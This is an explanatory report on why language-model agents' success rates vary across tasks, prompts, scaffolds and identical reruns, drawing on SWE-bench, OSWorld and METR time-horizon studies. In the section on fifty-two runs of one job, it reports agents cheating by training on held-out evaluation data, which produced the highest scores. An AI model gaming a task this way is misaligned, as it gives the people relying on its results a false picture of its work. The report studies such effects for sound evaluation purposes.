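# How the Success of Language-Model Agents Varies with Task, Prompt Wording and Tool Setup

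## What an agent's success rate measures

A language-model agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps. The model reads instructions, calls tools such as a command line or a web browser, and uses the results to continue until it or the surrounding program ends the run. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and do research, and agents have begun to trade with one another. An agent's quality is usually measured by its success rate, the share of its attempts that pass some check. This rate varies with the task, and it can also change on the same task when someone rewords the instructions, swaps a tool or updates the software around the model. A single success rate per agent is a good guide for choosing between agents only if these variations are small compared with the differences between agents.

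### One bug fix

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a validator that accepted usernames ending in a line break. The validator checked each username against a text pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix changes two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

This bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to change that code to fix the bug. It never sees the tests used to grade the change. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass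 afterward. A run (one attempt by one agent at one task) succeeds only if every test passes.

If the run fails, the cause may be the model or the scaffold. The model, meaning the trained language model by itself, may have got the behaviour of `$` wrong. A model only produces text, and the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the program that runs it as an agent: it supplies the prompts and tools, manages how much of the past conversation the model can see, retries after errors and decides when to stop. For example, the scaffold in *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of software maintenance, can replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, and any detail missing from the summary is lost for the rest of the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

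Failures could also come from the tool interface, which includes the names, descriptions, arguments and output formats of the agent's tools. Mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately simple scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. Version 1 extracted the model's commands from its ordinary text, while version 2 has the model issue them as structured tool calls. The maintainers of SWE-bench warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

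Prompts for the same kind of job also differ in wording. The prompt in *ChainSWE* asks for minimal changes, says that someone has already dealt with the test files, and suggests exploring the code first. The prompt in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) tells the agent to run any reproduction command in the bug report before and after the fix, and warns that it will never get the hidden tests. A competent engineer would treat these as the same assignment, but whether a model does has to be tested.

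Success also depends on the task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Chance affects the outcome too, because a model normally picks each next word by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. SWE-bench's maintainers set it to zero for version 1 of mini-SWE-agent, where the model allowed it, and leave it unset for version 2, so scores from the two versions can also reflect different temperature settings, even though they look alike.

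Finally, a failure may be the fault of the task rather than the agent. OpenAI had engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the intended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, are also broken. Some of those flaws help the agent, because an incomplete fix can pass when the tests cover too little.

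A model may also pass a task because it has already seen the solution. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix for the username task, down to the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. A pass on that task may therefore not show that the model can fix the bug itself.

### Success rates and log-odds

An agent's success rate is meaningful only for a stated set of tasks, and it depends on how often each task comes up. Anthropic's hypothetical agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Its overall success rate is 70% if the two tasks come up equally often, but the same agent's rate is 60% if the harder task comes up three times in four.

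Percentages are also awkward for adding up effects. A better tool might lift an agent from 50% to 60%, but it can't give ten points to an agent that already succeeds 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore often work in log-odds, defined for a success rate p as

ln(p / (1 − p)).

On the log-odds scale, a success rate of 50% is 0, 73% is 1, 88% is 2, and 27% is −1. The scale has no upper limit. An increase of 0.3 log-odds raises a success rate of 50% to 57.4%, but raises 90% only to 92.4% and 98% only to 98.5%.

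Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use this scale to analyse results from 22 agent benchmarks. Within one benchmark, they write the log-odds that a run succeeds as a sum:

baseline + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold).

The single terms are main effects. The scaffold's main effect is a shift that applies equally to every model. The terms in brackets are interactions, where a condition helps some agents more than others.

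Suppose models X and Y have success rates of 50% and 60% in the same scaffold. A new scaffold that adds 0.5 log-odds to both raises X to 62% and Y to 71%, so Y is still ahead. If the new scaffold instead adds 0.9 to X and 0.1 to Y, the average gain is still 0.5, but X ends at 71% and Y at 62%. A buyer comparing two models tested in the same scaffold can therefore ignore the scaffold's main effect, but interactions between model and scaffold are harder to ignore because they can reverse which model is ahead.

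An interaction between agent and scaffold can appear in percentage points but not in log-odds, or the reverse. If a scaffold adds 0.3 log-odds for every agent, its effect is the same for all of them on that scale, but a middling agent gains seven percentage points and a strong one gains two. However, if agent X beats agent Y in one scaffold and loses to it in another, the order reverses on both scales.

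Hardy and colleagues treat chance as part of the remainder, which is whatever the listed terms in the sum don't account for. The remainder also includes any effect specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold. They can't separate such effects from chance because benchmarks seldom repeat the same combination.

### What the record belongs to

Within-agent variation is the change in one named agent's success when the run, task, prompt wording, tools or scaffold changes. Between-agent variation is the difference in success between named agents, averaged over the same conditions. Both definitions depend on what an agent's name refers to, and there is no agreed definition of that.

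According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. If scores are attributed to the model, a model's scores from January and March measure the same agent, and any gap the upgrade caused is within-agent variation. If they are attributed to the complete, fixed system, including its scaffold, the upgrade produced a second agent, and the same gap is between-agent variation.

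SWE-bench's maintainers publish two rankings. The full leaderboard ranks whole systems, however their builders designed them. The other ranking runs every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so the remaining differences come from the models themselves or from how well each one works with that scaffold. Results from a single scaffold can't separate these two causes.

Hardy and colleagues put the choice of what to measure, which they call the object of measurement, before everything else. Someone buying a model and scaffold together wants to know how well the two suit each other, but for someone ranking models, that compatibility is a source of error. In their data, rankings of fixed model-scaffold systems are far more reliable than rankings of the models inside them.

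Operators also replace an agent's model while keeping its name, which neither kind of leaderboard allows for. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, treat an agent as a model, the files its operator controls (a role description, memories, standing rules) and the form in which it receives its tasks. They held the files and the form constant, swapped among three models, and tested whether the agent kept to the rules of 12 regulated fields when someone pressed it to break them. They counted a swap as a change of behaviour only if the difference exceeded that between two runs of the same configuration. Over 5,760 runs, some swaps exceeded this threshold and others didn't. Every model's output beforehand promised full compliance, so asking the agent would not have revealed these differences. The study measured rule-following and not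 task success, but its lesson for record-keeping also applies to success rates, because a customer who sees only the agent's name will experience a difference between models as inconsistency within one agent.

The name could also refer to several other things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated to it. They point out that every component of the configured agent, from its instructions to its credentials, can change. Reputation registries tend to avoid the problem by giving each agent an identifying number. A draft standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, requires every participant to register an identity. In one version of the draft, clients file feedback scores from 0 to 100 under that registration. The owner could presumably change both the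 model and the scaffold and keep the score.

In what follows, "named agent" means whatever the record belongs to, and the text says which it is where the difference matters.

### The beta reputation rule

Buyers want a score because it helps them decide whom to deal with and gives sellers a record to protect, and so a reason to behave well, as Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd note in their survey of reputation systems. Other agents want one for much the same reasons, since without a track record they would have to rely on what *Synergy* (2026) calls "self-reported claims".

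The simplest such score is one estimated success rate per named agent, whatever the tasks were: a single-score reputation. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule for computing it that researchers now apply to language-model agents. After r successes and s failures, the estimate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula comes from elementary Bayesian statistics. Suppose the agent has some unknown probability of success p, and that before any evidence every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each success multiplies the plausibility of a given p by p, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − p. After r successes and s failures the plausibility of p is therefore proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. This curve is the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is the estimate above. A newcomer with no record gets one half. Jøsang and Ismail's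 own example has seven successes and one failure, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. (They call 0.8 the most likely value. Strictly it is the average; the curve peaks at 7/8.)

The distribution narrows as more results are added. Its standard deviation is about 12 percentage points after seven successes and one failure, under 4 after 70 successes and 10 failures, and a little over 1 after 700 successes and 100 failures. The rule therefore provides a measure of uncertainty along with its estimate, which a bare average does not.

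Jøsang and Ismail added an optional forgetting factor for agents whose behaviour changes over time. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the old r and s by this factor, which is between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 keeps all past evidence, and a factor of 0 keeps only the latest result. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.9 for agents that negotiate with each other repeatedly. Each negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence, so the total stays below 10 and the estimate stays between 1/12 and 11/12 (about 92%), even for an agent that has never failed. Past a certain point, more history no longer makes the estimate more certain.

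The method of forgetting determines what happens to the estimate for an agent that provides no new evidence. In Sarker and colleagues' version, the estimate drifts back towards one half. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, shrinks both parameters of the distribution in proportion, so the estimate stays the same while the uncertainty around it grows.

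Jøsang and Ismail designed the rule for online trade between strangers and assumed that no participant can change identity, which is a strong assumption for software. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that when a new identity is cheap enough, the owner of an agent with a bad record can drop the old identity and start again, so reputation alone may no longer keep the owner honest.

The other assumption is statistical, and it would matter even if nobody cheated. The rule treats every recorded outcome, and the next one, as an independent trial with the same fixed probability of success, p. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) states explicitly that each rating is a distribution over "an underlying Bernoulli parameter", meaning the probability of success in a yes-or-no trial. *MiniRep* (2026), a study of agents that debate one another, includes the beta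 rule among its baselines, with one running record of positive and negative evidence per agent.

A fixed p does not require all tasks to be equally hard. If tasks arrive at random from the same mix, with the same wording, tools and scaffold, then p is the average over that mix and the rule works as intended. The rule can fail when the mix or the setup shifts, as it often does for real agents. Forgetting helps a little if the shift is slow and lasting, but not if the agent switches within hours between jobs it is good at and jobs it is bad at. If the record comes from one-line repairs to Django and the next customer wants a flight rebooked, r and s are evidence about p for Django repairs, not p for rebooking flights.

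## How much results differ between identical runs

The beta rule assumes that an agent's results vary by chance even when its tasks and setup stay the same. Every other effect has to be compared with the size of this variation. If someone rewords a prompt and the score rises by two points, they can attribute the gain to the new wording only if rerunning the old prompt would rarely have raised the score as much.

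### Why a rerun can end differently

Two runs with the same input often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token (a word or part of a word) instead of drawing one at random. The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01.

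The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics chips split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of their parts, and according to *DiFR* (2025), other customers' text can affect which parts those are. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that even if the computation is perfectly repeatable for a given batch, the output can still depend on which batch a request lands in.

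Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, and got 1,000 identical outputs from a small model, Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5% with the first version and 34% with a later one by another team.

An agent reads its own earlier output and acts on it, so one different token can determine whether a run succeeds, while in a chatbot it may change only the phrasing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero on a Django task: to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source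 code". The first run searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Two runs of one agent first differed at a median of token 5 at the normal temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Long tasks then offer many chances for a small slip to affect the result. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, shows that an agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 54% of the time.

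Identical runs can also differ because the agent's surroundings vary. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. To make the output of three smaller models deterministic, they combined temperature zero with batch-independent routines. One of these models, OpenCUA, still succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. If the routines worked as intended, the remaining differences must have come from the desktop and the web pages it loaded. Under these settings, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two of the models but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%.

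### Noise in a benchmark score

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of this noise in coding, with 60,000 runs. They tested three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each combination of model and scaffold ten times at each of two temperatures. The table gives the average success rate over ten passes through the benchmark, with the standard deviation between passes.

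| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the noise, and it reduced DeepSWE-preview's successes by a third or more.

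A developer who reports a two-point gain from one pass of each version may therefore be reporting luck. For a test that catches a real gain four times out of five, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, each version needs about

2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / gain)²

passes. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 9 passes to detect a gain of two points and 36 to detect a gain of one. Comparing two versions 36 times each on 500 tasks takes 36,000 attempts. Even then the result holds only for those 500 tasks. Reruns can't reduce the uncertainty about whether the gain would carry over to others.

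These models are far behind the current ones, which matters for the size of the noise. If runs are independent and each task i has its own success probability pᵢ, a score over N tasks has a standard deviation of

√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N).

Tasks that the agent solves half the time add the most variation between runs, while tasks it always or never solves add none. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured Claude Opus 5 at 96.6% on SWE-bench Verified. By the formula, the standard deviation at that score is at most 0.8 points. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, also reports less variation with a stronger model in the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex. Three identical passes scored 62%, 69% and 76% with the weaker model, Luna, and between 86.7% and 87.8% with the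 stronger one, Sol.

Scores vary more between runs when a benchmark is small. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), in which models revise their own scaffolds, scores each version on only 20 games. Nine reruns of one finished system showed that its original score of 53.6 was about five points above the average of all ten runs. That gap is larger than the study's average gain from revision, which was 2.8 points. This system had started at 20.4, though, so the reruns gave no reason to doubt that it had improved.

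When another language model grades the results, some of the variation between runs may come from the grader. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, reran two agents three times and found standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points. Grading the same finished runs three times gave similar standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.8 points.

### Noise on a single task

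A customer with one job cares less about an average over 500 tasks than about whether this job would succeed again. Two measures address that. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability p they are 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. Since p is unknown, researchers make m attempts, count the c successes, and ask what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success, or nothing but successes:

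pass@k = average of 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, six successes in ten attempts give a pass@2 of 87% and a pass^2 of 33%. With k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

The gap between the single-run success rate and pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k runs, shows how much the outcome depends on chance rather than on the task. In Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and solved 61.2% of tasks in all three runs. If every task had the same 70.2% chance of success, it would have solved only about 35% (0.702³) all three times. Most tasks must therefore have been near-certain successes or near-certain failures. The two percentages imply that between 73% and 86% of the tasks ended the same way in all three runs.

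By the same arithmetic, after two successes on a task, Claude's chance of a third on the same task was at least 93%. The beta rule, based only on the two successes, would put it at 75%. The chance of success on a task picked at random is 70%. Two successes are therefore stronger evidence about the same task than the rule implies, and weaker evidence about other tasks.

The task determines the outcome less strongly on some other benchmarks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation. Over three runs, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the scaffold Claude Code solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once, but it solved only 14 of those 47 (30%) every time. For Claude on OSWorld, the same share was at least 69%. More runs also reveal more tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. Over ten runs, GPT-5 in a scaffold called Agent S3 solved about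 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once and about 36% every time, so about 42% had mixed results. Chance seems to matter most for tasks near the limit of what an agent can do.

Some of the seemingly random variation between runs comes from ambiguous instructions. One OSWorld task asks the agent to make Times New Roman "the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for all future ones, but the grading script accepts only the second. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to spell out what the graders check, and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5. Reduced random variation explains only part of the increase, because some rewrites also supplied facts that the agent would otherwise have had to find.

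### Fifty-two runs of one job

Two successful runs can deliver work of different quality. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured quality by repeating one job many times. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and has up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the probability that the delivered program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148.

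Three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes), each run with two models, made six agents, and each agent did the job 52 times. The agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095, with a standard deviation of about 0.0036. Scores varied more between runs of the same agent, where the typical standard deviation was 0.0107. Retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did and any changes in the hosted services behind them.

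Small trials therefore often ranked these agents in the wrong order. When two scaffolds with the same model had three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Telling apart the two scaffolds that differed most would take about 66 runs of each. A planned upgrade to a larger model clearly raised the average, by 0.0091, but the larger model still lost to the smaller one 28% of the time when each had a single run. The upgrade also raised the average more than twice as much in the pi scaffold as in the other two, but this difference was no longer clear on flights from a later year.

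Repeating runs was much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. The best of three attempts with the smaller model had a median score of 0.7473, compared with 0.7482 for one attempt with the larger model, which costs about fifteen times as much per run. However, runs in which the agent cheated have to be excluded before the best is chosen. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these runs included the seven highest scores. The averages and standard deviations above exclude those ten runs.

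The study covers one task, and the researchers chose the three scaffolds that did best in a pilot, which probably made the agents more alike than a random selection would be. By contrast, Bjarnason and colleagues' agents ranged from 16% to 64% with noise of one or two points, so a single pass would put most of them in the right order. Noise is more likely to hide the difference between two agents when their scores are close and when each score averages over few tasks.

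### Changes nobody counts as a change

Runs recorded as identical may differ in ways that nobody wrote down. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by changing the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should affect the tasks. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a set of one normal run and one run on each of two altered desktops. The share of tasks that Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5 lost a net 10 tasks and Kimi 2.5 lost one, both within the range of chance. The effect on Claude is real but modest, and its single-run success rate fell by less than three percentage points.

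Limits on time and memory have a larger effect. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 models five times each on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with and without these limits. Removing them raised success rates by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. Under a tight time limit, a slow server could make a correct solution fail. To address this in version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that don't affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

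Benchmarks can also develop defects after release, because the outside software they depend on changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects of this and other kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them had mostly a main effect, raising the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changing their order (the rank correlation was 0.958).

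Finally, evaluators have to decide whether an interrupted run counts as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark of program optimisation, counts wrong output, timeouts and running out of memory as failures, but reruns or resumes anything that the infrastructure interrupted. It scored 768 runs and set aside 349 others because of failed connections to the model, cancellations and similar faults. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever its cause, arguing that leaving some out can inflate the score. Both rules are defensible, but the same agent would get different success rates under them. A reputation system that relies on clients' reports would probably mix the two, since a client often can't tell why a job failed.

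## How success varies with the kind of task

An agent's score on a whole benchmark usually varies by a few points between runs under the same conditions, but changing the kind of task can take the same agent from near-certain success to near-certain failure. People find it hard to predict which tasks an agent will struggle with, because the tasks that are hard for a model often aren't the ones that are hard for a person.

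### The jagged frontier

The usual name for this unevenness, the "jagged frontier", comes from a 2023 experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues imagine a line between the tasks a model does well and those it doesn't. They call the line jagged because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

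The 758 participants worked at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some consultants developed a new product for a fictional shoe company, in 18 tasks that ranged from inventing ideas to writing marketing copy. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this second job so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong.

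On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. On the brand problem, about 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

The experiment measured people working with a model, so part of the loss came from consultants who accepted a wrong answer they might otherwise have avoided. It also included only one job outside the frontier, which the researchers had picked for that purpose, so it shows that the frontier can be jagged but not how often users will encounter tasks outside it. The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). By then GPT-4 was several generations out of date, and where these two jobs fell in 2023 is weak evidence about current models.

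### Jaggedness measured against people

Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model with people on each of several tasks:

z = (model's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores.

Each z-score is limited to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result can't outweigh the others. The set of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index, J. A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them on every task, has a J of 0.

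The worked example uses two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 problems, on which people average 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles, on which people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
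| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

If human scores follow a normal distribution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than about 97% of the contestants in mathematics and worse than about 84% of people on the puzzles. Its successor's performance is more even across the two tasks, mainly because it improved more on the puzzles. The example only illustrates the method, because it covers two tasks and newer models have replaced both of the models compared. The human scores also come from different groups, with strong contestants in mathematics and a more ordinary group on the puzzles.

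The index, J, measures how far a model's pattern of strengths departs from the human pattern, not how much its success rate varies between tasks. An agent with average human scores would solve 42% of the mathematics problems and 64% of the puzzles, but its J would be 0. A perfect agent would solve every problem in both sets, but its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57, giving a J of 0.47. J is therefore more useful for warning people where their intuitions will mislead them, one of the uses Morris and colleagues have in mind, than for predicting whether an agent will succeed at a task.

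J also depends on which tasks go into the profile. Morris and colleagues discuss choosing them by mental ability, such as memory or reasoning; by practical skill, such as coding or writing; or by what people use AI for. They suggest measuring whole systems as well as models alone, since tools can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

### Task length as a predictor

How long a task takes a skilled person is a rough but useful guide to whether a model can do it. The evaluation group METR built a measure on this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

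log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the success rate is 50%, so h is called the model's 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β.

The time a task takes people strongly predicts whether an agent will succeed at it. METR found that the models of early 2025 almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. The longest horizon was then about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every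 3.6 months.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at only 50% of 27-hour tasks, so it can't be relied on for jobs of that length. With an illustrative β of 0.6, it would succeed at 95% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 5.4-hour tasks and 23% of 108-hour tasks, which take nearly three working weeks. A customer with a three-week project would learn little from the agent's success rate on one-hour tasks unless they also knew how quickly that rate falls as tasks get longer.

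However, the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Outside that range, the relation was close to linear. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

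The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, presumably because such errors shift all models' horizons similarly. These errors matter more for forecasting whether a job will succeed than for comparing two models.

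### Work that is hard to check

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty if they involve different kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

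A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current rate of progress a model could be some 18 months behind on one kind of work compared with another. The comparison is loose, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a composite index of other scores, and the companies' figures come from different tasks and probably from different ways of judging success. Some of the gap may therefore be due to how the horizons were measured.

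METR's own results in late 2026 also varied by task. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also improving on tasks like these, but from a lower starting point.

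A likely cause is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the answer, as it can for most code and much mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in those two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

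If this explanation is right, agents from different developers should have many of the same strengths and weaknesses, because all the leading developers train models this way and lack automatic checks for the same other kinds of task. Whether agents are this similar matters a great deal to anyone choosing between them.

### Parallel and crossing unevenness

Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of the tasks of one type and 50% of those of another. The table gives two possible rivals.

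| Agent | First task type | Second task type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| B, parallel to A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B, crossing A | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If B's success rates are parallel to A's, both agents succeed much less often on the second type of task, but A does better than B on both types. A's average of 70% is then a poor forecast, since it is 20 points too low for the first type and 20 points too high for the second. A buyer can still use the averages to choose between the agents, because the one with the higher average is better at both types.

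When two agents are each better at a different type of task, their average success rates don't show which one to use for each type. Agents A and B have the same average, but A is 20 points better on the first type and 20 points worse on the second. If a buyer's work is split equally between the types, either agent alone would complete 70% of it, while sending each task to the better agent for its type would raise that to 80%.

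When agents' success rates rise and fall together across tasks, the variation is mostly a main effect of the task. For the ranking of agents to change between tasks, there must also be a strong enough interaction between task and agent.

METR fits a separate slope β for each model, so two models' success curves can cross even when tasks differ only in length. For example, a model with a horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.4 would succeed at 40% of 40-hour tasks, against 24% for a model with a horizon of 15 hours and a slope of 0.8. On one-hour tasks, the model with the shorter horizon would succeed more often, by 96% to 85%, making it the better choice for someone with mostly short tasks.

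### The general factor

Factor analysis can show how much crossing there is. Psychologists developed it to study why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For language models, the researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher standardises each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models. If that sum captures most of the total variation, the models have a strong general factor, and a model that is ahead on one benchmark will usually be ahead on the others.

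Standardising scores removes any difference in difficulty between benchmarks. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on an easy benchmark, and 30%, 20% and 10% on a hard one. After standardising, both sets of scores become 1, 0 and −1. The two benchmarks correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, although every model scores 60 points lower on the hard one. A strong general factor is therefore evidence against crossing unevenness, but it is compatible with any amount of parallel unevenness.

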